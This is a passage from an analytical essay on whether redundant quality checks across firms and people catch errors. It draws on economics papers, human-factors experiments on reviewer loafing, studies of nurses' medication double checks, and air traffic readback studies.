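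Some firms' choices affect the others more. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, add a third airline that is much more likely than the other two to pass on a dangerous bag. When the third airline doesn't screen, screening is worth 63 to each of the other two but costs 85, so they don't screen either. If a regulator or trade association makes the third airline screen, the value to each of the others rises to at least 90, and they start screening voluntarily. Their expected costs fall from 433 to 85 each. The third airline's expected costs also fall, from 352 to 200, but only because the others follow. The other two could therefore profit by paying the third to start screening.

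This is called tipping, and it can't happen when the checks are substitutes. If a rule forces one firm in the five-firm example to check, one of the other checkers can stop, and the total stays at three.

Heal and Kunreuther trace the difference to what a check covers. El Al, the Israeli airline, screened the bags it received from other airlines as well as its own. Such an airline gains less from screening as more of its partners screen, just as a vaccine is worth less to someone whose neighbors are all immune. A pharmacist who reviews doctors' prescriptions is like El Al, while a firm that inspects only its own work is like the airlines that screen only their own bags.

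Even when firms inspect only their own work, other firms' checks add little to the value of a firm's own check if errors are rare. Suppose each of four other firms spoils 0.2% of items. Together they spoil less than 1%, so they reduce the value of a fifth firm's check by less than 1%. Two equilibria would exist only if the check cost almost exactly what it was worth. The airline example depends on assuming a 20% chance of receiving a bomb, which is far higher than the error rate in most supply chains. Tipping is more plausible on a computer network where a single infected machine can infect all the rest. Kunreuther and Heal find that the value of protecting one more machine on such a network approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows without limit.

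### Lapses that nobody sees

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. In Heal and Kunreuther's account, terrorists checked in the bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security procedures. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and again in London. Staff at both airports did not inspect it because they assumed someone had done so at the point of origin.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gives a reason why such assumptions can last for years. When defenses are redundant, a lapse in one has no immediate, visible effect, so people may not notice it, while the savings are easy to see. How much one person can safely relax a defense also depends on which defenses others have already relaxed. Rasmussen concludes that such defenses are likely to degenerate steadily when pressure to cut costs dominates.

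In the five-firm example, a firm that drops its check might wait years for a warning. Suppose the chain handles 10,000 items a year. With five checks, one error escapes about every 31 years, and with four, about every six years. The firm that drops its check saves $50,000 in the first year and has an 85% chance of seeing no escaped error, so its managers would have little reason to think anything had changed. A second firm could drop its check too, and less than one error a year would still escape on average. With two checks left, about four errors escape each year, and somebody would probably start asking questions. This feedback makes a gradual loss of all the checks less likely than a sudden one, at least when errors are as common as one in 100.

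When a firm removes a check, firms later in the chain also get some warning that earlier firms do not. If the first firm stops checking, errors reaching the second rise from 20 a year to 100, and a reviewer there who used to catch 16 would notice the jump to 80. If the last firm stops, the first four see no change in their own work. A pharmacy is therefore more likely to notice that a doctor's practice has removed a check than the reverse.

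Rasmussen uses the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge to show how separate decisions can combine. One branch of his diagram of the causes links the ship's impaired stability to equipment that the shipyard added, the designers' stability analysis, truck companies' routines for excess loads, and excess passenger numbers. Other parts cover the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the decision to transfer the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, standing orders, time pressure, and the captain's planning. These contributed to a changed docking procedure, the crew's working patterns, and unsafe rules of thumb.

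In Rasmussen's account, the people who made these decisions worked at different times, and each was trying to keep down costs in their own area. He describes them as belonging to different parts of a shipping company, but the diagram also includes a shipyard and truck companies, so the decisions were spread across more than one firm. An investigator can easily lay out the dangerous combinations afterward, but a manager deciding how many passengers to allow would have had trouble seeing that the safe number depended on how truckers loaded their vehicles.

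Rasmussen makes the same argument about Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, attributing these accidents to a systematic drift under cost pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures. He adds that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause, another cause would very likely have set off the accident later. His evidence supports the claim that hidden lapses can build up. But it comes from court reports on disasters, so it can't show how often they do, or how many organizations under similar pressure kept their defenses intact.

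Telling other firms about a removed check may help them, but such openness can also encourage free riding. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) models a network of firms that can protect themselves separately or share the cost of removing risks at the source. When each firm knows only its own costs and actions, all have a clear incentive to join a network-wide agreement, partly because members learn what the others are doing. When this information is public, a firm can see that others are protecting the network and benefit without paying, and there may be no way to share the costs that keeps every firm in the agreement.

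The five-firm example has a similar trade-off. If every firm published its staffing, the firms would avoid a situation where all five drop their checks because each believes the others are still checking. But two firms would also learn that they could safely leave the work to the other three.

### Warranties, recalls and reputation

Firms already pay for many of the errors they let through, which is a serious objection to the argument so far. A supplier may owe compensation under a warranty, a manufacturer pays for recalls, and both may lose customers. If each firm therefore bears the full loss from the errors it lets through, it has no reason to keep too few checks. A firm that removes a reviewer may simply have found a cheaper way to prevent errors.

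Dropping inspection can be efficient if suppliers have another reason to send good parts. Taylor and Wiggins (1997), in *Competition or Compensation*, compare two ways for a manufacturer to buy parts. In what they call the American system, suppliers bid for each contract, orders are large and the buyer inspects the goods. In the Japanese system, the buyer places small, repeated orders, pays a premium and does not inspect. A supplier that sends bad parts risks losing the premium on future orders. They conclude that the better system depends on the cost of setting up production relative to the cost of inspection.

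*The delivery and control of quality in supplier-producer contracts* (1995) models how price rebates and warranty costs affect a supplier's choice of quality and a producer's inspection policy. Whether such charges would keep a shared check in place depends on how large they are and which firms pay them.

In the five-firm example, an ordinary warranty doesn't solve the problem, because it only moves the loss from one firm to another. If contracts put the whole $100,000 on the first supplier, the other four firms no longer have any reason to check. The supplier keeps its own reviewer, and 2,000 errors per million escape, compared with 80 when the firms split the loss equally. The firms, deciding separately, would keep four checks if contracts charged each of them the full $100,000 for every escaped error, or $500,000 in total. Varian works out which fines and liability rules would restore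 the best level of effort in his model.

The supplier could also pay other firms to check. Three more checks would save it $160, $32 and $6.40 per item and cost $5 each, so all three would be worth paying for. But the supplier would have to know which firms handle its goods, reach agreements with them and verify that their reviewers actually do the checks. This is reasonable to expect between two firms that trade every week, but harder in a long chain, where a firm may deal only with its immediate neighbors.

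One error can damage the reputations of several firms, whereas a warranty normally makes only one firm pay. The damage to reputations may also be very uneven. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan recount that in January 2013, tests found horse meat in products sold as beef in Britain and Ireland. Contractors and subcontractors across Europe had handled the meat, and one supplier had adulterated it on purpose to save money. Tesco and other retailers lost sales, and their reputations suffered. Few of the shoppers who knew Tesco's name would have known the names of the subcontractors.

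#### Are the penalties large enough?

*Quality investment and inspection policy in a supplier-manufacturer supply chain* (Hsieh and Liu, 2010) assesses whether the penalty on defective parts is reasonable. It models a game in which a supplier can inspect parts before shipping them, and a manufacturer can inspect both the parts on arrival and the finished product. Both firms also decide how much to spend on preventing defects. The paper compares four versions of the game, which differ in how much the firms know about each other's choices.

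In *Policies in a Supplier-Manufacturer Supply Chain Considering Production Quality and Inspection*, a doctoral dissertation on the same kind of supply chain, Liu (2010) numerically compares the supplier's expected penalty for a defective part with the effect of such parts on the manufacturer's profit. The penalty is much smaller in all four versions, so the supplier has too little reason to check its parts, even under a contract with a penalty clause.

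Hsieh and Liu assumed the penalty in their model, so their result shows that a seemingly sensible penalty can be too low, but not that real ones usually are. *A note on “Quality investment and inspection policy”* (Aust, Bräuer and Buscher, 2014) also showed that their solutions are not always the best ones for two of the four games. Solutions at the edge of the permitted range can bring considerably higher profits. Inspecting everything or inspecting nothing would be solutions of that kind.

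Penalties can also work between two firms but fail in a longer chain. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2013) observe in *Quality Assurance Contracts in a Multi-Level Supply Chain* that firms have increasingly replaced inspection with penalties that apply only after a product has failed. They compare the two methods for a brand owner that can't see how carefully its partners work. Penalties can be more profitable than inspection when the brand owner makes the product itself from a supplier's part, but inspection can be more profitable when it hires another company to manufacture the product.

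The reversal comes from the cost of motivating a manufacturer whose effort the brand owner can't observe. Inspection keeps defective parts and products from being passed on at full price, which limits what the manufacturer can earn from poor work. A penalty imposed after the sale has no such effect. Dong and colleagues show that the reversal can happen, but they don't show that it always does.

The main example is the American toy company Mattel, which recalled a large number of toys in 2007 because their paint contained too much lead. One of its main contractors, Lee Der Industrial, had bought the paint from another company. Mattel certified its paint suppliers, and paint from certified suppliers could skip inspection at the factory. Mattel did audit, and it canceled Lee Der's shipments after tracing the fault, but by then it had lost a great deal of money and much of its reputation for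 quality because of the recall. The risk of such losses had given Mattel a strong reason to prevent the error, and Lee Der stood to lose a customer it had supplied since 1993, but the paint still reached the toys.

#### Can anyone tell who let the error through?

A penalty also requires someone to identify the firm at fault. In the airline example, investigators might not be able to tell whether the bomb was in a transferred bag or one of the airline's own. Kunreuther and Heal note that an insurer normally pays for its own client's losses, whoever caused them. They knew of no case where a court had held one party liable for another's damage for failing to invest in protection. Their paper dates from 2002, so the law may have changed, but losses are still hard to trace.

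Tracing is even harder for products that firms mix together. *Milking the Quality Test* (Mu, Dawande and colleagues, 2016) studies milk in developing countries, where small farmers sell to collection stations and the stations sell to large dairies. Some farmers add water, starch or other cheap substances that get past an inspection by sight or smell. Once a station has combined the milk of 100 or more farmers, a test of the mixture can reveal poor quality but not who caused it. A full test of each farmer's milk would identify who was responsible, but it is expensive.

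The stations have a reason to test, because dairies pay them more for better milk. In Mu and colleagues' model, a station with no competitors tests enough farmers to make adulteration unprofitable, unless testing costs too much. But when two stations compete for the same farmers, it is always possible that neither tests and all the farmers adulterate their milk. Governments often fix the price that farmers receive, so the stations can't outbid each other, and the one that tests less attracts more farmers.

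Mu and colleagues applied the model to published figures from India. A station earns $1.80 on 10 kilograms of pure milk before testing costs, and a full test also costs $1.80. A station that pays the full price for the lowest grade of milk still earns $0.24. The model predicts that a single station would test some of the farmers and receive pure milk. With two stations, the only predicted equilibrium is no testing and low quality, and changing the figures by about 10% does not alter this. Mu and colleagues also report that actual testing is usually minimal and that quality problems are more likely in countries where milk is scarce.

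The five-firm example leaves out competition for suppliers, which gives a firm another reason to remove a check. In that example, a check costs its owner $5 and brings it too little in return. A strict milk station also loses suppliers to its rival, and a good reputation with the dairies doesn't help if the station can't get enough milk. A pharmacy might face similar pressure if patients whose prescriptions it questions take them somewhere else.

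Cheaper tests can even make the milk worse. A station that tests slightly less than its rival can attract all the farmers, but it then has twice as many to test. When tests are expensive, that extra cost can deter the station from testing less. Cheaper tests weaken this deterrent, so testing less becomes profitable if the station would earn more from all the farmers' low-quality milk than from half the farmers' pure milk. Mu and colleagues therefore warn that subsidizing tests could lower quality when stations compete.

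## Do several reviewers catch as much as the multiplication predicts?

In some experiments they do, and in others a second reviewer adds almost nothing. The product formula treats each reviewer's chance of catching an error as fixed, but people may try less hard when they know someone else is also checking. Psychologists call this social loafing. It can happen even when every error is equally easy to see, so it is a separate problem from errors that are hard for everyone.

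Loafing has to be fairly severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one person working alone catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. If misses are independent, two people do better as long as each catches more than about 55%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.2. For very good reviewers, a smaller drop in each person's catch rate cancels the benefit. If one person alone would catch 99%, two people must each stay above 90% to do better.

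### Two people watching the same machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and watched an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. They could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two sets of raw data. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

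People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people in pairs checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the second person added nothing. Two people who each checked 112 diagnoses at random would cover about 137 between them, and two who each checked 85 would cover about 119. Since the pairs covered slightly more than 119, they seem to have fallen short of 137 because each person checked fewer diagnoses, not because partners overlapped more than chance would predict. The gap between people working alone and people in pairs also widened during the 48-minute session, as those alone checked a little more and those in pairs a little less.

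The machine in that experiment never made a mistake, so there were no failures to find. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, counted failures found as well as checks, and added a group of pairs who expected individual feedback. In pairs who didn't expect it, each person found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. Those who expected feedback monitored the system about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so it can't have taught anyone to do the task better, and expecting it must have made them try harder.

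Loafing is more likely to cancel the benefit of a second person when one person alone would already catch most failures. Under the product formula, a 25% fall in each person's detection probability cancels that benefit if one person alone would catch about 89% of failures. If one person alone would catch 60%, a pair with the same fall would miss about 30% of failures, compared with 40% for one person working alone.

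### One reviewer after another

Firms in a chain usually check work in sequence, and the later firm may or may not see the earlier firm's verdict. If it doesn't, its check is blinded. In 2022, Cymek and Dietrich Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded checks in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had two other tasks besides quality control. According to Cymek's summary of the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024), nobody loafed when the checks were blinded. When people could see the verdicts of a very reliable partner, they checked much less and missed more defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. In both arrangements, pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

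For the 2024 study, Cymek removed the other tasks and used a search that imitates reading mammograms. Participants moved a small window over 320 blurred images to sharpen them and looked for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. One image in ten contained an E. The partners weren't actually connected, and Cymek combined their results afterward.

In the blinded experiment, with 60 people, those working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two independent inspectors with the solo detection rate would have found about 64%. The pairs did better than that because their members individually found about 50% and 46%, somewhat more than the people working alone, though that difference may be due to chance. Two independent inspectors with the members' rates would have found 73%, so the members' misses were close to independent. That is plausible for letters placed at random by a computer,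 but it is weaker evidence about prescriptions, where some errors look right to almost anyone.

Another 57 people took part in the nonblinded experiment, in which second inspectors saw marks that they believed were a partner's but that a script had made. The script marked every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 seconds, and people working alone 7.6 seconds. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 34% of the targets, people working alone found 36%, and pairs found 67%. So seeing a partner's marks did little harm this time. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the 2022 study may have made people rely more on their partners. If so, the 2022 result is more relevant to a pharmacist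 who is also serving customers.

Seeing the marks also had the advantage of fewer false alarms. Second inspectors averaged 0.4 false alarms over the whole nonblinded experiment, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. In the blinded experiment, pairs raised nearly twice as many false alarms as single inspectors.

A reviewer can also become less effective without spending less time. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others saw marks that supposedly came from a robot that had already inspected the boards. Every defect was marked until the last quarter of the task, when five were not. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, a miss rate of 15%, while people following the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. Both groups searched for about as long, uncovered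 about as much of each board and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that people following the robot looked without really taking in what they saw.

That result is fragile because it depends on five defects and its reported significance appears to come from a one-sided test. But if it holds up, a manager would not notice the problem by timing reviewers or asking them how hard they work.

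### Why feedback and blinding change the result

Cymek and colleagues cite a theory that people work at a shared task only as hard as they expect their effort to help produce an outcome they value. Individual feedback gives them a reason to try, because someone will know what they contributed. The first inspector in a nonblinded sequence has a similar reason, since the next person can see the work. This may explain why first inspectors in the 2024 study spent longer on the images than anyone else.

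Hiding the previous reviewer's verdicts removes a reason to check less carefully. A reviewer who sees that those verdicts are always right learns that there is little left to find. It is then fairly reasonable to spend less time checking, but this becomes a problem when the previous reviewer makes more mistakes than usual.

If this explanation is right, people should relax more after a good reviewer than after a mediocre one. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, tested this with a routine error-checking task. In Cymek's summary, people spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when a less reliable person had. In Bertović (2016), *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, second inspectors performed better when they believed that an experienced colleague had gone first, although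 the study had predicted that they would relax. The supposed colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that their work was needed.

Cymek reports that in a Dutch mammogram screening program, second radiologists found slightly more cancers and raised slightly more false alarms when they couldn't see the first radiologist's reading than when they could.

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and blinding doesn't make errors more common. Researchers have found this low-prevalence effect in airport baggage screening and in mammography. It matters in a chain because each good check makes errors rarer for the next reviewer. In the five-firm example, one item in 100 has an error when it reaches the first reviewer, but only 16 in a million still have one when they reach the fifth. The fifth reviewer might miss more than 20% of those even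 without knowing that anyone else had checked. Blinding also can't help if two reviewers rely on the same faulty reference book.

### Two nurses checking one medicine

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. This check takes place within one employer rather than between firms, but there is more field evidence on it than on most other double checks. Watson and Sides remark in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

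*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. If the two sets of medicines were otherwise alike, the second nurse stopped about 29% of the remaining errors, far fewer than the 80% assumed in the five-firm example.

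In the most detailed study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's records. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed more than nine in ten of these checks, but only 36 (1%) were independent. Nearly all the rest were what the researchers call primed, meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other. For example, a nurse might say what dose she had calculated before her colleague calculated it.

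When the hospital required double checks, they had no significant link with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a complete double check, which left a small group for comparison. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence would have helped. The study is good evidence that nurses rarely do the kind of check that the product formula describes, but weaker evidence about what such a check would achieve.

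Nurses in the study also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the hospital didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors tended to be less serious. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a commentary on the study, very few of these optional checks were independent either, so priming alone can't explain why the required checks seemed to do so little. Perhaps nurses paid more attention when they had their own reason to ask for help. Careful nurses may also make fewer mistakes and ask for more checks, in which case the checks themselves account for less of the difference.

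Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which is a lot of nursing time for a check that may not work.

A double check can also miss the step where the mistake happened. Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, filmed 15 teams of doctors and nurses treating a mannequin. One nurse preparing an anesthetic read the dose for another drug on the line above, and the mannequin received 320 milligrams instead of 32. The researchers identified 29 errors that a double check could have caught. In 14 of these, the nurses checked the wrong step. The study counted only errors that reached the mannequin, so it can't show how many others the checks stopped.

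*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads and crowded medication rooms, or because no colleague was available. They were also less likely to check when they thought the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check improved compliance in a few studies. But the studies usually measured compliance by whether a second check was recorded, not by whether the nurse had worked out the answer separately. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly.

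### Can more reviewers make errors more likely to escape?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding security forces at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. Cymek and colleagues describe his illustration, in which loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15% as the crew grows. Crews of two or three still do better than a single operator, but larger crews do progressively worse, and eventually worse than one operator.

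A similar calculation works for reviewers. Suppose one person alone catches 80% of errors, and each additional reviewer lowers everyone's chance of catching an error by 15 percentage points. Two reviewers together then catch 88%, three catch 87.5%, four catch 82%, and five catch only 67%. These figures aren't a forecast for real chains, because the decline is an assumption and the experiments above never had more than two people check the same thing.

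W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, made a similar complaint about factories in *Out of the Crisis*. He held that inspecting everything twice, the way companies usually did it, was less reliable than inspecting it once, because each inspector relied on the other.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when this would happen among people who respond only to incentives. A team of n people guards a system, and each of them suffers a punishment B if an error gets past everyone. Member i chooses a miss probability mᵢ to minimize

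p × (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ) × B + c(mᵢ)

Here p is the chance that an error occurs, and c(mᵢ) is the cost of monitoring carefully enough to miss only a share mᵢ of errors. In equilibrium all members choose the same miss probability m, which satisfies

p × mⁿ⁻¹ × B = −c′(m)

A larger team lowers the left side, since other members are more likely to catch the error, so each member relaxes and m rises. Whether the whole team also misses more depends on how quickly careful monitoring becomes expensive. Cheng shows that adding members makes the system more reliable only if

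|m × c″(m) / c′(m)| > 1

Roughly, halving the miss probability must more than double the effort needed for the next small improvement. When the effort rises that steeply, a reviewer who relaxes a little saves a lot of work and has no reason to relax much further.

Suppose a person working alone would choose to miss 10% of errors. If halving the miss probability quadruples the effort needed for the next improvement, two people each miss about 22%, and together they miss 4.6%. If that effort rises by only about 40%, two people each miss 46%, and together they miss 22%, more than twice as many as one person would. If it exactly doubles, the second person makes no difference. This last case is Varian's total-effort model with identical parties.

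Cheng offers no data on which side of the line real reviewers fall. The model also assumes that every member receives the full punishment regardless of team size. Firms that split a fixed loss would relax their checks further.

### What a removed check was worth

A check may be worth very little if the reviewer pays little attention. Suppose two firms review the same items, and each reviewer has relaxed until they catch only 55% of errors. Together they miss about 20%, as many as one attentive reviewer who catches 80%. One firm could then remove its check without lasting harm, provided that the other firm's reviewer starts paying full attention again.

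That only happens if the other firm knows about the removal. If it doesn't, its reviewer keeps catching 55%, and the share of errors that escape rises from 20% to 45%. So a removal that the two firms could have made safely together becomes dangerous when one makes it without telling the other. There is slight evidence that people do respond when a partner performs worse. In Cymek's nonblinded experiment, people working alone and first inspectors searched less of each image as time went on. Second inspectors did not, and may even have searched slightly more after the script stopped marking targets.

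A check catches more errors when it is blinded, meaning that neither reviewer sees the other's verdict. If each reviewer then catches 80% of errors, only 4% escape, and removing either check raises that to 20%. These reviewers may look the same in the records as the two who had relaxed, with as many signatures and perhaps as many minutes per item.

When a supplier's certificate travels with the goods, the next firm's reviewer is nonblinded. The reviewer sees a favorable verdict before inspecting anything, usually from a supplier whose earlier certificates proved correct. Mattel went further and let certified paint skip inspection. A firm can keep the certificate and still get a blinded check if its reviewer inspects a sample before reading the certificate. Any disagreement between the two would then be informative, and the certificate could still help the reviewer avoid a false alarm.

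None of these experiments tested reviewers at different firms, so it isn't clear how much they would loaf. A pharmacist has a professional license to protect and knows that an investigator could trace a mistake to the pharmacy, which may work like individual feedback. Reviewers may also have less reason to trust a stranger at another firm than a colleague. But the airport staff who handled the Lockerbie bag assumed that someone had inspected it at its point of origin.

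### Measuring a check with planted errors

A firm can measure its reviewers' detection probability by planting known errors in the work they check and counting how many they catch. Some airports do this with baggage scanners that insert images of fake threats into the X-rays. The fake threats also make targets less rare, which should help screeners notice real ones.

Planted errors can also reveal which kinds of error reviewers miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants typically handled six of eight items correctly. But only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, while 95% drew up the correct volume, a difference that an average over all the items would hide. The typical participant also completed only one of the seven steps of a double check.

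The planted errors have to resemble the ones that reach the reviewer in normal work. If earlier firms have removed the easy errors, a test full of obvious mistakes such as tenfold overdoses will overstate how well the last reviewer detects errors. The test also has to include enough errors, because a reviewer who catches 15 of 20 might have a true detection probability anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Finally, the testers must be sure they can retrieve every planted error before it reaches a patient, which is easier with documents than with pills.

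Two firms could use the same method to measure how a certificate affects a reviewer's attention. They would attach the certificate to a randomly chosen half of the planted errors. If the reviewer caught 80% of the errors without the certificate and 55% of those with it, showing the verdict first would have lowered the catch rate by 25 percentage points.

### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

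Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and counting the marked fish in the next catch. For errors, two reviewers check the same items separately and compare their lists of the errors they found.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B also finds 60% of errors in general, B's 30 errors are 60% of the total, so there are about 50. As a formula,

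estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two lists contain 46 different errors, so both reviewers probably missed about four. When the numbers are small, a small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If the lists had 20 errors in common instead of 24, the estimate would be 60 errors in total, with 10 missed by both reviewers.

The reviewers must work without seeing each other's findings. If B copied A's list, the overlap would be complete and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed errors. Both reviewers must also see the items before anyone corrects them. In a supply chain, the earlier firm would have to set aside uncorrected copies of a sample for the later firm to check, which is practical for invoices or prescriptions but hard for most physical goods.

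Blinding does not make two reviewers' misses independent if both find the same errors hard. The table reuses the 10,000 easy and hard errors from the earlier example, along with its reviewers. The ordinary reviewers miss most of the hard errors, while the specialist catches most of the hard errors but only half of the easy ones. The top row shows what would happen if the reviewers' misses were independent.

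| Pair of reviewers | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with independent misses, 80% each | 6,400 | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Two ordinary reviewers | 7,300 | 8,767 | 67 | 1,300 |
| Ordinary reviewer and specialist | 4,160 | 11,154 | 1,514 | 360 |

The two ordinary reviewers find so many of the same errors that few seem to remain. The formula estimates that they missed 67 errors, but they actually missed 1,300. It overestimates the number missed when one reviewer is the specialist, because reviewers with different strengths find few of the same errors even when they catch nearly all of them between them. A firm that relied on the formula could therefore mistake its best pair of reviewers for its worst.

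Planting some hard errors would expose the mistake. The two ordinary reviewers would both miss about 64% of them.

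## What does aviation show about checks between firms?

Aviation has a check between organizations that researchers can measure without planting any errors. An air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction by radio, such as a new altitude, and the pilot repeats it. The controller listens to this readback and corrects any mistakes. The pilot usually works for an airline and the controller for a government agency, so no single employer manages both sides of the check. Control facilities record the conversations, so an analyst can later count both the mistakes the controller corrected and those the controller did not correct.

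### Pilot readbacks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs most of the country's air traffic control. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight centers that direct planes between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) did the same for control towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which guides planes through the crowded airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of recordings from June 2016, again covering traffic between airports.

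| Setting and year of study | Controller transmissions per hour (approximate) | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Corrected by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between airports, 1993 | 107 | 3,576 | 27 | 24 (89%) |
| Between airports, Kansas City, 2017 | 183 | 1,169 | 9 | 7 (78%) |
| Towers, 1994 | 234 | 8,444 | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Approach control, 1996 | 273 | 9,409 | 81 | 49 (60%) |

Wrong readbacks were rare, at about six per 1,000 instructions, and controllers corrected 68% of them overall. If controllers had stopped listening, uncorrected errors in these recordings would have roughly tripled, from 44 to 136, compared with a fivefold rise from removing one check in the five-firm example. Controllers can also still catch an uncorrected error before it causes an accident, because the radar screen shows when a plane is at the wrong altitude.

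Controllers corrected a smaller share of errors where they had more to say. With only four settings, this could be a coincidence, and the settings also differ in the kinds of instruction controllers give. The numbers of errors are also small, so the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 96% for the 1993 study and from about 50% to 70% for approach control. But the pattern fits Cardosi's remark that during busy periods, a controller's attention may already be on the next instruction while the pilot is still reading back the last one.

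Controllers missed some kinds of error much more often than others. In approach control, they corrected 11 of 14 wrong altitudes and 16 of 21 wrong radio frequencies, but only 13 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may do better with altitudes and frequencies because they assign the same ones all day. If a second controller with the same strengths and weaknesses also listened, both would miss about 18% of the errors, compared with 16% if every kind were equally hard. Differences between kinds of instruction therefore make the two only slightly more likely to miss the same errors. A noisy radio or a sudden rush of traffic could have a larger effect.

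A controller can catch one mistake in a pilot's reply and miss another. In an exchange from the 1993 tapes, a controller told a pilot to keep to 200 knots and gave the local air pressure, which pilots need to set their altimeters. The pilot read back 300 knots and the wrong pressure. The controller corrected the pressure, which came last, but not the speed.

Pilots and controllers were worse at checking who was speaking. In 29 cases in the 1993 study, a pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and only 11 of these discrepancies were corrected. The tower and approach studies also found that fewer than half of such discrepancies were corrected. None of the 29 cases led to a serious problem, which may be why most were left uncorrected.

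Readbacks also let some errors through no matter how carefully the controller listens. If the controller gives the wrong altitude and the pilot repeats it, the readback sounds correct. A pilot who answers only "roger" gives the controller nothing to check, and about 6% of the instructions in the 1993 study got this kind of reply. One pilot on the approach tapes read back the right frequency and then dialed the wrong one.

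Some pilots seem to rely on the controller's check. Cardosi writes that some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will catch any error. This resembles the loafing in the laboratory experiments, although it's impossible to tell from the tapes how often it happens. Pilots in the 1993 study did ask for a repeat 51 times, nearly twice as often as they made a readback error.

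Other counts give quite different figures. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, analyzed 51 hours of recordings from 2006 and found substituted or transposed information in about 4% of pilots' responses, several times the rate in the other studies. Under their more detailed scoring rules, another 67% of responses left something out. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2023), in slides about software for detecting readback errors, puts human detection at only 40–60%. The slides list better statistics on these errors among the project's remaining needs.

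#### Replacing the readback with text

The FAA planned to start texting routine instructions in 2019 to pilots flying between airports. A pilot can't mishear a text message, so the change removes a source of errors along with the check that used to catch them. Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller could still send the wrong instruction and a pilot could still misread it. But eight of the nine readback errors in their recordings involved radio frequencies, and a pilot can reread a written frequency before dialing it.

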